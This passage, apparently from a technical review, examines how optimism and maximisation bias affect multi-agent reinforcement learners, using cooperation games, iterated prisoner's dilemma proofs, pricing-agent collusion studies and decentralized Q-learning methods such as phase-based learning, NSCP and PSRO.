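They also subtracted a constant from every reward during training, which substantially improved performance. They describe this as both encouraging exploration and countering overestimation. It works much like high starting values, because the network's initial estimates stay the same while the values it has to learn become lower. Rarely visited states then look better than familiar ones until the agent learns about them. In an endless task, subtracting a constant lowers the true value of every action equally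 and leaves the noise unchanged, so it doesn't remove the bias from taking the maximum. The improvement is therefore better evidence for optimistic initial values than for bias correction.

### Optimism without a maximum in the target

Zhao and colleagues removed optimism from the value estimates. They used policy gradient methods, which adjust the probability of each action directly. These methods use an advantage, which is how much better or worse an action did than the agent's estimate for that state. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

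The optimistic version, OptiMAPPO, changes every negative advantage to zero. If an agent attempts a good joint action and its partner makes a mistake, the failure doesn't directly reduce the probability that the agent will try again. A network still learns the average value of each state under the current policies, and its target contains no maximum over actions. A softer version multiplies negative advantages by a number η between 0 and 1. An advantage of −4 becomes −2 when η is 0.5, while η = 1 gives ordinary MAPPO.

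In the climbing game, OptiMAPPO earned a reward of 11 per round, the maximum, while MAPPO earned 7. In the penalty games with penalties between 25 and 100, OptiMAPPO earned 10 per round and MAPPO earned 2. Two methods that add more general exploration, NA-MAPPO and MAVEN, earned no more than MAPPO in any of these games. Across all 19 tasks, OptiMAPPO outperformed strong competing methods on 13 and matched them on the rest.

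On simulated robots whose parts were controlled by separate agents, OptiMAPPO learned more slowly at first because ignoring negative advantages discarded information about poor actions, but it usually reached a better final result. On a robot divided among six agents, performance improved steadily as Zhao and colleagues lowered η. They didn't test the method with random rewards, where a lucky outcome could distort learning as it can with other optimistic rules.

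### The comparison with hysteretic DQN

Zhao and colleagues also compared OptiMAPPO with hysteretic DQN, a deep Q-network that gives less weight to downward updates. They used six kitchen layouts from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks must divide tasks such as collecting onions, filling pots and fetching plates. For each layout, they chose the best weight from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A lower weight makes the agent more optimistic. Even with this tuning, hysteretic DQN performed poorly, while OptiMAPPO matched or outperformed the other methods on every layout.

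Zhao and colleagues examined how the weight affected hysteretic DQN on two layouts. Q-values rose as the agents became more optimistic, and the most optimistic agents had the lowest returns. They conclude that optimism made the overestimation worse, which cancelled the benefits of optimism. They think OptiMAPPO avoids the problem because it estimates the value of the current policy instead of using a maximum.

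The high Q-values alone don't show that maximisation bias was responsible, because hysteretic updates can produce very large values without any choice between actions. Suppose a state has one action, which pays +1 or −1 with equal probability and leads back to the same state. Its true value is 0. With γ = 0.99 and a small learning rate, an agent that gives downward updates a weight of w settles near

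(1 − w) / [ (1 + w)(1 − γ) ]

This is about 11 for w = 0.8, 33 for w = 0.5 and 67 for w = 0.2. Each update favours the lucky payoff, and the agent then uses the inflated value in its next target. Double Q-learning wouldn't correct this overestimation, because with one action there is no maximum over noisy estimates.

Hysteretic DQN and OptiMAPPO also differ in ways other than their optimism. Hysteretic DQN learns from stored experience, while OptiMAPPO learns from experience collected with its current policy and trains its value network centrally. To isolate the effect of maximisation bias, an experiment would have to add a double estimator to hysteretic DQN and keep its other settings the same.

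Comparing MAPPO with OptiMAPPO gives clearer evidence that a team can benefit from optimism without maximisation bias. The two algorithms differ only in how they treat negative advantages, and neither uses a maximum in its value target. OptiMAPPO's improvement in the climbing and penalty games must therefore come from deliberate optimism. This result doesn't rule out some additional benefit from maximisation bias in Q-learning.

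### Team performance and individual best responses

Nearly all of these experiments measure a team's return or win rate, usually after centralized training. As in the climbing game, a higher return may only mean that the agents have reached a better equilibrium. It also doesn't show how quickly an agent would find a new best response if a partner changed.

In QMIX, an agent's own values only need to rank its actions correctly. The mixing network can rescale these values, so they aren't estimates of the agent's future reward. When Pan and colleagues report overestimation, they compare the team's value with the team's reward. That comparison can't show whether one agent places too high or too low a value on an action it has abandoned.

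Centralized training also gives the algorithm information that an independent learner lacks. If a partner starts choosing a different action, QMIX can link the new reward to the new joint action, whereas an independent learner observes only that the reward for its own action has changed.

WDDQN, MaxMax Q-learning and hysteretic DQN do train independent learners, but in their tests all the agents learn together and are evaluated on their shared reward. None of these tests includes a sudden change in one partner's policy. To separate optimism from maximisation bias, a test with such a change would need four versions of the same learner: ordinary and hysteretic updates, each with a single and a double estimator. It would also need to record the payoff of every available action against the partner's new policy, since a rise in reward alone doesn't show that the learner has found its best response.

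## Optimism and best responses when interests conflict

Agents that share a reward all benefit from reaching a better equilibrium. When their interests conflict, two agents can both get high rewards even though each could get more by changing its own policy, so a high reward is even weaker evidence that an agent has found its best response. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, cooperation can be a best response for agents that remember the last round, but never for agents without memory.

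### The prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two agents play the same game over and over. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, use the payoffs of Banchio and Mantegazza's investment game, where cooperating means investing. With a growth factor of 1.8, an agent earns:

| Agent's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
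|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Defect | 3.8 | 2 |

An agent with one round of memory uses both players' last choices as its state. It has four states and two actions, so its Q-table has eight entries. The table shows four policies it could learn.

| Last round | Always defect | Lose-shift | Grim trigger | Pavlov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
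| Both defected | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Only one cooperated | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Best response to itself? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Bertrand and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.6. If the partner always defects, defecting forever is worth 2/0.4 = 5, while cooperating once and then defecting is worth 1.8 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.8. If both agents follow Pavlov, cooperation is worth 3.6/0.4 = 9. An agent that defects once earns 3.8, then 2 in the next round, when both defect, and 3.6 in every round after that, which is worth 8.24. Always defecting and Pavlov are therefore both equilibria. Pavlov remains one as long as the discount factor is above 0.125. With a lower factor, the extra 0.2 from defecting now would outweigh the discounted loss of 1.6 in the next round.

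Lose-shift is not an equilibrium. After both agents defect, it cooperates next, which is worth 7.5, but defecting while the partner cooperates is worth 7.7.

### How high starting values lead to Pavlov

Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learners can switch from always defecting to Pavlov if their starting Q-values are high enough. They studied self-play, in which both players choose actions from the same Q-table and the first player's experience updates it. In the simplest version, the agents never explore and begin by defecting. The theorem sets three conditions, given below with the numbers for this game.

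1. The value of cooperating after mutual defection must start above 5. While both agents defect, the value of defecting falls towards 5. Once it drops below the value of cooperating, both agents cooperate, and their policy becomes lose-shift.
2. The value of cooperating after mutual cooperation must start above 6.5. Under lose-shift, the agents alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and the value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards 6.5. Once it drops below the value of cooperating, the policy becomes Pavlov. To keep the agents from going back to always defecting on the way, the proof also limits the starting values after mutual defection. Cooperating must start below 6.5, and defecting must start below the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation.
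3. The value of cooperating after mutual cooperation must start below 9. Continued cooperation moves this value towards 9. If it started higher, it would fall, and defecting could look better again.

If R is the reward for mutual cooperation and P the reward for mutual defection, the three thresholds are P/(1 − γ), R/(1 − γ) − (R − P)/(1 − γ²) and R/(1 − γ).

These starting values are optimistic only relative to what the agent can get from a defecting partner. Against such a partner, cooperating is worth 4.8 in any state, so the first condition requires overestimating that value by just over 0.2 and the second by more than 1.7. But once both agents follow Pavlov, cooperating is worth 9, which is more than either starting value.

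Optimism moved the agents from one equilibrium to another and raised the value of the game for each agent from 5 to 9. It did not help them find a best response they lacked, because they were already playing best responses when they always defected. The theorem also doesn't show that the agents could keep adjusting to a partner that changes repeatedly, because the effect of the starting values fades as the agents update them.

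Experience with an earlier partner can also create this optimism. Bertrand and colleagues suggest first training the agent against a partner that chooses at random. In every state, the agent then values defecting at 7.25 and cooperating at 7.05, so it defects, but its value for cooperating is well above 5. These values don't meet part of the second condition, yet with a learning rate of 0.1 the updates still lead to Pavlov within ten rounds. The conditions, though sufficient, are therefore not necessary. Bertrand and colleagues also trained a deep Q-network against a random partner for 500 iterations before it played itself, and it reached Pavlov after about 6,000 iterations.

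A second theorem covers agents that explore. If the learning rate α and the exploration rate are small enough, they reach either lose-shift or Pavlov with high probability, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. In simulations with 100 runs for each pair of rates, cooperation was most common when both rates were low. When the agents took their lower-valued action 20% of the time, they never learned to cooperate.

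The proofs depend on self-play, because a shared table makes both agents switch at the same time. With separate tables, one agent would usually switch first. It would earn 1.8 for cooperating, while its partner would earn 3.8 for defecting and so have less reason to switch. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which separate learners moved between several strategies but played Pavlov most of the time.

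Maximisation bias does not affect the version without exploration, because nothing in it is random. If noise made every maximum 0.2 too high, the first switch would be harder. The value of defecting would settle at 5.3 instead of 5, while the value of cooperating, which the agents are not updating, would stay the same. Cooperation would then need a higher starting value to overtake defection.

### Optimistic and pessimistic starts

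Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared optimistic and pessimistic starting values for pairs of agents with separate Q-tables. All Q-values started either at the value of cooperating forever (optimistic) or at zero, the value of defecting forever in these games (pessimistic). The agents remembered one round and explored at a constant rate. Schaefer simulated 100 games of a million rounds for each of 150,000 combinations of payoffs, discount factor, learning rate and exploration rate.

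Cooperation was less common across the whole range of games when the agents' starting values were pessimistic. Schaefer found that cooperative strategies began to appear beyond a boundary calculated from the payoffs, the discount factor and the agents' settings. The boundary was the same for both kinds of starting values, although cooperation increased less sharply across it when the agents started pessimistically.

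Starting values still matter after a million rounds because some entries in the table hardly ever change. If both agents prefer to defect and explore with probability 0.01, they both cooperate by chance only about 25 times in a million rounds. In the round after each of these, each agent cooperates again with probability 0.005, so its value for cooperating after mutual cooperation may never change from its starting level.

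Schaefer counts a pair as cooperative if mutual defection doesn't last forever and neither agent cooperates alone more than half the time, so the cooperation rate doesn't measure how often agents found best responses. Many of these pairs had learned to cooperate whatever happened, and each agent could have earned more by defecting. The definition also excludes pairs that always defect, which is always an equilibrium, and pairs in which both agents learned grim trigger, which can be one. The comparison is good evidence that optimistic starts increase cooperation, but it doesn't show that they make best responses more common.

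### Why pricing agents miss profitable deviations

The 2,048 pricing agents that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained also cooperated, although few played best responses. Their prices settled about 67% of the way from the single-round equilibrium price (1.473) to the monopoly price (1.925).

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues explained such prices as the result of reward and punishment. When they forced one agent to cut its price for one round, its rival cut its own price in response, and then both prices rose again. In their account, high prices survive because the agents have learned to punish price cuts.

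Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced this pattern. The rival cut its price in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs, and both agents returned to their earlier behaviour in 1,006. On average, the forced cut raised the agent's profit by 0.035 in that round but lowered it by 0.208 afterwards, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then ran further tests with the agents' policies frozen.

| Test | Result |
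|---|---|
| Force one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level | The rival still cut its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs |
| Pair each agent with a program that cooperates until the agent cuts its price, then punishes it forever | 1,577 of 2,048 agents cut their price within four rounds |
| Pair agents from different training runs | Prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly price |

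The agents' response to a price increase suggests that they were not specifically punishing price cuts. In 914 pairs, the two policies led back to the same price or cycle of prices from every possible state, and therefore after any disturbance. The size of the Q-table did not prevent punishment, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote policies by hand that punished price cuts and fit in a table of the same size.

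These tests alone don't rule out reward and punishment, because a rule that punishes any change in price can still be part of an equilibrium. The stronger evidence against this is that the agents could have profited by deviating. Punishment sustains high prices only if it makes every deviation unprofitable, but in this experiment it did so only for a single price cut followed by a return to the old policy. The agents missed an average gain of 17.5%, which they could have earned with policies that took the rival's reactions into account and kept deviating when that was profitable.

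The agents had too little experience to discover such policies. Each agent's Q-table had 3,375 entries, one for each combination of 225 states and 15 prices. Two million training steps would have allowed nearly 600 trials of each entry if the agent had spread them evenly. But as exploration faded, the agents kept to a narrow range of prices, and prices stayed high because nothing led the agents to try more profitable deviations.

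But a lack of experience doesn't produce high prices on its own. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso gave the agents 200 prices to choose from, each agent's Q-table had 8 million entries, four times the number of training steps. Prices settled only 23% of the way to the monopoly level. For prices to rise higher, the agents had to visit some states often enough to learn to coordinate, and then stop exploring before they learned to exploit each other.

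### Spontaneous coupling

Banchio and Mantegazza offer another explanation for cooperation, based on infrequent exploration. Their agents have no memory of earlier rounds, so they cannot punish defection. The agents tend to switch between cooperating and defecting at nearly the same time, so each learns the reward for cooperating mostly while its partner is cooperating, and the reward for defecting mostly while its partner is defecting. Because the agents explore rarely, their estimates for the action they are not currently choosing stay out of date, which leads them to cooperate again after a period of defection. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling, because the agents' estimates become correlated even though they explore independently.

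With a growth factor g and exploration rate ε, they prove that cooperation can persist only if

ε < 1 − √( (2 − g) / g )

The limit is 0.67 for a growth factor of 1.8 and 0.18 for a factor of 1.2. Above the limit, both agents learn to defect. Below it, the starting values determine whether they learn to defect or reach a point where both actions have the same value and the agents keep alternating between them. The proof assumes that both agents start with the same values and treats learning as a continuous process.

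For a growth factor of 1.8, an exploration rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the formula gives about 35.1 for both values, close to 36, the value of permanent cooperation. The agents then prefer cooperation about 99% of the time. In the simulations, Banchio and Mantegazza started the agents with values above 36. The agents learned to defect when the growth factor was low but cooperated most of the time when it was high.

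The payoffs are the same as in Bertrand and colleagues' game, but cooperation is never a best response for agents without memory. High starting values that lead these agents to cooperate can therefore increase their rewards while keeping them away from their best responses.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that coupling may also explain how their pricing agents settled on high prices before exploration ended. Banchio and Mantegazza had expected memory to increase collusion by making punishment possible. The pricing agents remembered the previous round, so they could have learned to punish price cuts, but they apparently did not.

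### Overestimation in two-player Pong

Overestimation is unusually easy to check for in a zero-sum game, because the two players' predictions of their rewards under their current policies should add up to zero.

*Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) trained two deep Q-networks to play Pong against each other, each moving a paddle to return a ball. The player who scored received 1 and the other lost 1. After 50 training rounds of 250,000 steps each, both networks predicted a future reward of about 0.5 in most situations, so their predictions added up to about 1.

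Part of this difference may not have been an error. A Q-value estimates the return if the agent acts as well as possible from then on, but its opponent still chose 5% of its moves at random during training. Each player could therefore expect to earn something from the other's mistakes.

The experiment also lowered the reward for scoring in steps from 1 to −1, while the player who missed the ball always lost 1. Rallies were long only at the two lowest rewards, with about 410 paddle bounces per point at −0.75 and about 655 at −1, compared with fewer than eight at every other setting. The paper suggests that more accurate Q-values might have led the agents to cooperate earlier in training and with a weaker incentive. This suggestion contradicts the idea that overestimation helps agents adapt to each other, but the experiment tested neither.

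### Double Q-learning in a public goods game

When reputations could change in Xie and Szolnoki's simulation, players using Double Q-learning contributed more often than those using ordinary Q-learning. Whether this brought the players closer to their best responses depends on how much reputation added to their payoffs.

When reputation added nothing and the multiplication factor r was 2, almost all players using Double Q-learning stopped contributing. This was their best response, since contributing lowered their payoff whatever their neighbours did.

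When reputation made up 30% of the payoff and r was still 2, most players using Double Q-learning contributed. Suppose all players have the highest reputation, 10, and all contribute. A player that stops contributing gains 0.98 per round from the game itself. But if it never contributes again, its reputation falls to 1 within about ten rounds, which lowers its payoff by 2.7 per round. Contributing is therefore better than permanently defecting, although occasional defection might be better still.

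In conditions like these, an increase in contributions could mean that more players found a good response. The result would then favour the algorithm with less upward bias in its targets, although the two algorithms also differed in how players chose actions.

### M-Qubed

M-Qubed combines optimism with protection against its risks. In *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, Crandall and Goodrich (2011) designed it for repeated games in which an agent knows its own payoffs and sees its partner's actions, but doesn't know its partner's payoffs. The agent may therefore not know whether its partner is an opponent or a potential collaborator. In their example, the agent chooses a or b, its partner chooses c or d, and the agent's payoffs are the same in three different games.

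| Choices | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff, competitive game | Partner's payoff, shared interests | Partner's payoff, conflicting interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and c | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| a and d | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b and c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b and d | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

In a single round, *a* is the agent's best response to either choice by the partner. In the competitive game, the partner should choose *c*, and the agent can't expect more than 0.3. With shared interests, the partner should choose *d*, and both earn 1. The game with conflicting interests is a prisoner's dilemma. If both players keep choosing their single-round best responses, they earn 0.3 and 0.4, but if they compromise on *b* and *d*, they earn 0.7 and 0.6.

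M-Qubed balances three tendencies:

- The best-response tendency uses reinforcement learning to estimate the long-term value of each action. The state includes recent choices, so the agent can learn how its own behaviour affects its partner's.
- The cautious tendency moves the agent towards the policy with the highest guaranteed payoff when attempts to compromise fail. In the example, this means choosing a, which always pays at least 0.3.
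- The optimistic tendency encourages the agent to take risks that could lead to a better compromise, such as choosing b in the hope that its partner will choose d.

Crandall and Goodrich proved that M-Qubed's long-run average payoff is at least what it could guarantee alone, whatever its partner does. When two M-Qubed agents played each other, their average payoffs approached the Nash bargaining solution, a compromise that maximises the product of the players' gains over what each could guarantee alone. Ordinary Q-learning had neither property in their comparison of algorithms.

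Crandall and Goodrich also entered M-Qubed in a round-robin tournament and in evolutionary tournaments with 17 learning algorithms from the literature. It performed very well across many two-player games. The tournaments tested the whole algorithm, so its success can't be credited to optimism alone.

M-Qubed also does not show that maximisation bias is useful, because its optimism is a deliberate part of its design. It learns with Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the value of the action the agent takes next instead of the maximum. Sarsa can still overestimate if the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

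Crandall and Goodrich argue that an agent may have to give up its immediate best response to influence what its partner learns. In the game with conflicting interests, an agent whose partner chooses d can earn 1 by switching from b to a. But its partner then earns nothing and has a reason to switch to c, which would leave the agent with 0.3 per round instead of the 0.7 it earned from the compromise.

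## Finding best responses without relying on overestimation

Optimism is meant to make an agent retry actions whose values are out of date. Several methods deal with outdated values more directly. Agents can keep their policies fixed while they learn, slow down part of the learning, model the other agents, or respond to a mixture of the others' past policies. Most of these methods still take a maximum over noisy estimates, so they do not remove maximisation bias.

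### Holding policies fixed in phases

*Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015) divides learning into exploration phases. No agent changes its policy during a phase, so each faces a fixed environment in which ordinary Q-learning works. Each agent follows these steps:

1. It follows its current policy, but takes a random action with a small probability.
2. After every step, it updates its Q-values. The learning rate starts afresh in each phase, for example at 1/n on an action's nth try in that state.
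3. At the end of the phase, it lists the policies that its Q-values put within a small tolerance of the best in every state.
4. If its current policy is on the list, the agent keeps it. If not, it still keeps it with a fixed probability, called inertia, and otherwise switches to a random policy from the list.

The fresh learning rate matters for abandoned actions because the first try in a new phase completely replaces the old value. In the earlier example, where action B's reward rises from 0 to 2, B overtakes A after one try instead of seven.

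Inertia keeps agents from always switching at the same time. Suppose one hunter chooses stag and the other hare. Each one's best response is to copy the other, so if both switch, they are mismatched again. With an inertia of 0.5, there is a 50% chance that only one switches, which puts them at an equilibrium.

The method works in weakly acyclic games, where agents starting from any set of deterministic policies can reach an equilibrium by switching one at a time, each to a best response that is better than its current policy. Team games and the stag hunt are weakly acyclic, but matching pennies isn't, because it has no equilibrium without randomisation. Arslan and Yüksel proved that if the phases are long enough and the tolerance and exploration rate are small enough, the agents will be at an equilibrium in any late phase with a probability as close to 1 as the designer wants. That equilibrium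 may not be the best one, and agents that both choose b in the climbing game, for example, would stay there.

Arslan and Yüksel simulated a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the state shows whether both players cooperated in the last round, but is wrong 30% of the time. Two of the 16 policy pairs are equilibria. The agents explored with probability 0.1 and could change their policies 1,000 times.

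| Steps per phase | Share of phases at an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 53% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 100 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

When phases last ten steps, an agent takes the action its policy avoids only about once every two phases, so it often gets no new evidence about that action during a phase. When phases last 100 steps, it takes that action about five times per phase.

However, the learner reacts slowly when its partner changes. If a partner switches permanently from hare to stag at the start of a phase, a learner with an inertia of 0.5 follows after two phases on average. With phases of 1,000 rounds, that takes 2,000 rounds, compared with about 220 for the ordinary Q-learner in the earlier example. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2021) derived bounds on the length and number of phases needed in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games*. They also extended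 the method to Q-values that are linear functions of a few features. In that version, the agents reach only an approximate equilibrium, in which each policy is a best response according to the simplified Q-values.

### What happens to the bias inside a phase

Arslan and Yüksel use costs instead of rewards, so their target contains a minimum over noisy cost estimates. This makes future costs look too low, which is maximisation bias with the sign reversed. Longer phases reduce the bias because the noise has more time to average out. But learning rates that start at 1 also produced the large overestimates in Wagenbach and Sabatelli's grid. An agent that picks the wrong policy because of a biased estimate must also keep it for at least one whole phase.

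Since the environment is fixed during a phase, an agent could use Double Q-learning within each phase to reduce overestimation bias and rely on the phases to handle change. Each of the two Q-tables would learn from half the steps, so the phases might need to be longer.

Arslan and Yüksel's second algorithm removes the minimum from the target. In each phase, the agent compares its current policy with one randomly chosen alternative. It keeps a separate table for each policy and computes each target from the value of the action that policy would take next. At the end of the phase, the agent considers switching only if the alternative looks clearly better in some state and not clearly worse in any. Noise can still make the wrong policy look better, but the targets no longer pass on the largest estimate. The algorithm also converges in more games than the first, because an agent can switch to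 any better policy and not only to a best response. However, it tests only one alternative per phase.

### Phases without a shared schedule

Both algorithms require the agents to agree on when each phase ends. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) lets each agent choose its own phase lengths, as long as none is more than a fixed multiple of another. Other agents may then change their policies in the middle of an agent's phase, so that agent's data come from two environments.

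Yongacoglu and colleagues' remedy is a constant learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, 22 new trials reduce the weight of everything the agent learned before to about 10%. With a 1/n rate and 100 earlier trials, the same reduction takes 900 new trials. Inertia also helps, because it makes the other agents more likely to keep their policies long enough for the agent to catch up. Yongacoglu and colleagues proved that the agents will be at an equilibrium with high probability if their learning rates are small enough and their phases are long enough for those rates.

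The constant learning rate that removes outdated values also preserves some maximisation bias. A smaller rate reduces this bias but makes the agent forget more slowly, so the phases must be longer.

### Updating values more slowly than policies

Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, need no phases. Their method is for two-player zero-sum games with several states. Each player keeps a value q(s, a) for each of its own actions and a separate value v(s) for each state. It chooses actions by Boltzmann exploration, which gives action a the probability π(a | s), and makes two updates:

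q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + [ α / π(a | s) ] [ r + γ v(s′) − q(s, a) ]

v(s) ← v(s) + β [ Σ_a π(a | s) q(s, a) − v(s) ]

The rate β shrinks faster than α, so the state values change more and more slowly compared with the action values and the policy that depends on them. While the state values barely change, each state resembles a repeated game with fixed payoffs, in which the players can adapt to each other. In the simulations, α was 1/c^0.9 and β was 1/c after c visits to a state. The ratio of α to β grows slowly, and after 1,000 visits α is only about twice as large as β.

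Dividing the learning rate α by an action's probability directly addresses neglected actions, because the agent makes larger updates for actions it rarely chooses. In the example with A and B, the agent tries B on 5% of steps. With α = 0.1, the adjusted rate would be 0.1/0.05 = 2, which the method caps at 1. The first try therefore replaces B's old value, and B overtakes A after about 20 steps instead of 140. The drawback is that a single lucky reward would also replace the old value.

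Sayin and colleagues proved that the state values converge to their equilibrium values if the players can keep reaching every state and the temperature, which controls how random their choices are, falls slowly to zero. If the temperature stops at a small positive number, the values end up close to equilibrium. If an opponent's policy settles down, the player also learns a best response to it, even if that policy is poor. In their supplementary materials, they point out that minimax Q-learning, an older method for zero-sum games, lacks this property because it always optimizes against the worst possible opponent. In matching pennies, against an opponent that shows heads 90% of the time, it would keep choosing at random and earn 0 on average, while a best response earns 0.8.

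These guarantees hold only in the limit, and the temperature can have to fall extremely slowly. With one simulation's settings, it would go from 0.07 to about 0.066 over a million visits to a state. The learning rates also shrink towards zero, so a player would respond ever more slowly to an opponent that keeps changing.

The average in v(s) gives more weight to actions with higher estimates, including those that are too high by chance, so the target can still be too high even though it contains no plain maximum. For two actions worth 0 with errors of +1 or −1, this average is 0.38 too high in expectation at a temperature of 1, while the maximum is 0.5 too high. At a temperature of 0.1, the two errors are almost the same. Updating v(s) slowly smooths out some of this noise before it reaches the targets.

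### Modelling the other agents

An agent that can see what the others do doesn't have to infer their behaviour from its own rewards. Weinberg and Rosenschein (2004), in *Best-Response Multiagent Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, use this in NSCP, short for "non-stationary converging policies". The agent keeps a Q-value for every joint action and counts how often each opponent has chosen each action in each state. It treats these frequencies as the opponents' current policies and chooses its best response to them. With one opponent, whose estimated probability of playing b is p(b | s), the target is

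r + γ max_a Σ_b p(b | s′) Q(s′, a, b)

The NSCP learner estimates the reward for each combination of actions separately from the probability that the opponent will choose each action. Suppose it has learned that hunting stag together gives a reward of 4, and its partner has hunted hare for 100 rounds. If the partner switches to stag, the learner only has to watch until its estimate of the probability that the partner chooses stag exceeds two thirds, which takes just over 200 rounds. The independent learner with a 1/n learning rate needed about 4,000 rounds because it learned about stag only when it hunted stag itself. An NSCP learner that counted only the last 20 rounds would switch after 14, although Weinberg and Rosenschein's proof doesn't cover that version.

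The method's Q-values provably converge to those of a best response if each opponent's policy approaches a limit. An opponent may keep changing forever, and may even be learning, as long as its changes shrink toward zero. The proof also assumes that opponents change only at intervals of known length. It doesn't cover opponents that keep making large changes, and the method doesn't guarantee an equilibrium when all agents use it.

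In an experiment, a predator chased a prey that gradually shifted from moving in one direction to another over 1,000 games, then kept its new policy for 1,000 more. Averaged over ten repetitions, NSCP caught the prey in fewer steps than Q-learning in both periods.

NSCP's main drawback is its table of joint actions, which grows quickly with the number of agents. Its target also still includes a maximum, but over less noisy values. An independent learner's reward for hunting stag varies with the partner's choice, whereas each joint action in the stag hunt has a constant payoff. Modelling the partner can therefore reduce maximisation bias without a double estimator, although noise from the environment still causes it.

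### Responding to an average of past opponents

In fictitious play, a method from game theory, each player chooses a best response to its opponents' average behaviour so far. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium. In matching pennies, players that keep switching between heads and tails can therefore reach equal odds on average, a mixed strategy that a greedy Q-learner cannot represent.

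*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) adapted this idea to neural networks. In neural fictitious self-play, each agent trains two networks. A deep Q-network learns a best response from recent games, and a second network learns to imitate the agent's past best responses.

1. Before each game, the agent decides which network to use. It picks the best-response network with probability 0.1 and the average network otherwise.
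2. It stores every step in a memory of recent experience, from which it trains the best-response network.
3. When it plays its best response, it also stores its actions in a second memory, which keeps a random sample of its whole history. The average network learns from this sample.

The agents mostly play their average strategies, which change more and more slowly, so each agent faces nearly stationary opponents. In the other 10% of games, they play their latest best responses, which show the direction in which the averages are about to move.

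Heinrich and Silver tested neural fictitious self-play on Leduc Hold'em, a small poker game with six cards and two rounds. They measured exploitability, the average amount that best responses could win against the learned strategies, which is zero at an equilibrium. Neural fictitious self-play reached 0.06. For comparison, they ran plain DQN agents with 12 combinations of learning rate, exploration and memory, and used the best one. Its greedy strategy was highly exploitable. They also trained a second network to record DQN's average behaviour without influencing its play, to check whether that average approached an equilibrium. It didn't.

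Heinrich and Silver attribute DQN's worse performance to its training data. DQN agents learn only from games between their current greedy strategies, which cover few situations and change abruptly. Both methods use the same target, with the same maximum, so the improvement came from making the opponents change more slowly, without any correction of maximisation bias. The maximum in DQN's target also wasn't enough for it to track changing opponents well.

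Heinrich and Silver also added errors to an exact version of fictitious play by passing back, with some probability, the value of a random action instead of the best one. More errors made the results worse, but the strategies kept improving. Because these errors lower the values, the test shows that the method tolerates underestimation, but not how well it tolerates overestimation.

The method also worked in Limit Texas Hold'em, a full-sized poker game. Against the three best programs from a 2014 competition, it lost between 14 and 52 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand, while a player that always folds loses 750 thousandths.

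A best response to an opponent's average policy can still be a poor response to its current policy. If the opponent abruptly and permanently changes its strategy, its old behaviour stays in the average for a long time. Neural fictitious self-play is therefore better suited to finding an equilibrium in training than to adapting to one particular opponent.

### Keeping a population of policies

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) keep past policies separate instead of averaging them into one network. The method starts with a few policies for each agent and repeats four steps.

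1. It plays the policies against each other to estimate their payoffs.
2. It calculates a mixture of policies for each agent, for example an equilibrium of the game restricted to these policies.
3. It trains a new best response for each agent while the others keep to their mixtures.
4. It adds the new policies to the population.

In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with rock adds paper and then scissors. By then rock is useful again, and the mixture gives each policy a third of the weight. A single learner that had stopped playing rock would have to relearn it, whereas PSRO only has to change the weights.

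Training a separate best response for every agent takes many games. In the Leduc experiments in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, 100 rounds with 10,000 training games for each of the two agents came to two million games. The 2026 version instead collects one set of games per round and trains all agents on it. This halves the number of games for two agents and would reduce it by more for larger groups.

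Sharing experience brings back the problem of abandoned actions, because the shared games contain few examples of actions that the current mixtures avoid. In Kuhn poker, which is small enough for the data to cover every situation, the shared version did about as well as ordinary PSRO. In Leduc poker, it stopped improving while ordinary PSRO kept improving.

The most effective single remedy was to let each agent follow its unfinished best response for part of the data collection. When agents used this targeted exploration for half of their decisions, the shared version came close to PSRO's accuracy with half as many training games. Random exploration helped less. It worked best on 10% of decisions, and using it on more than 40% gave worse results than adding no exploration. Adding ordinary PSRO training every tenth round to the targeted version closed the remaining gap in accuracy.

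A theorem for two-player zero-sum games limits the harm from this exploration. If agents explore with probability δ, payoffs span a range R and each trained response is within x of the best, then no agent can gain more than x + 2Rδ by deviating from the final mixtures. With δ = 0.1, exploration adds at most a fifth of the payoff range to this possible gain. But at δ = 0.5, the most successful setting in the experiments, the limit is at least R, which no gain could exceed anyway, so the theorem does not explain the good results there.

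The poker experiments calculated best responses by taking the maximum over the estimated values of the next actions. Sharing experience makes errors in these estimates harder to correct, because an agent that learns from a fixed set of games can't test an overvalued action until the next round of data. One variant avoids relying on poorly supported estimates by copying the current mixture wherever it has little data. It did better than the basic version of experience sharing but worse than targeted exploration.

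### Adding a double estimator

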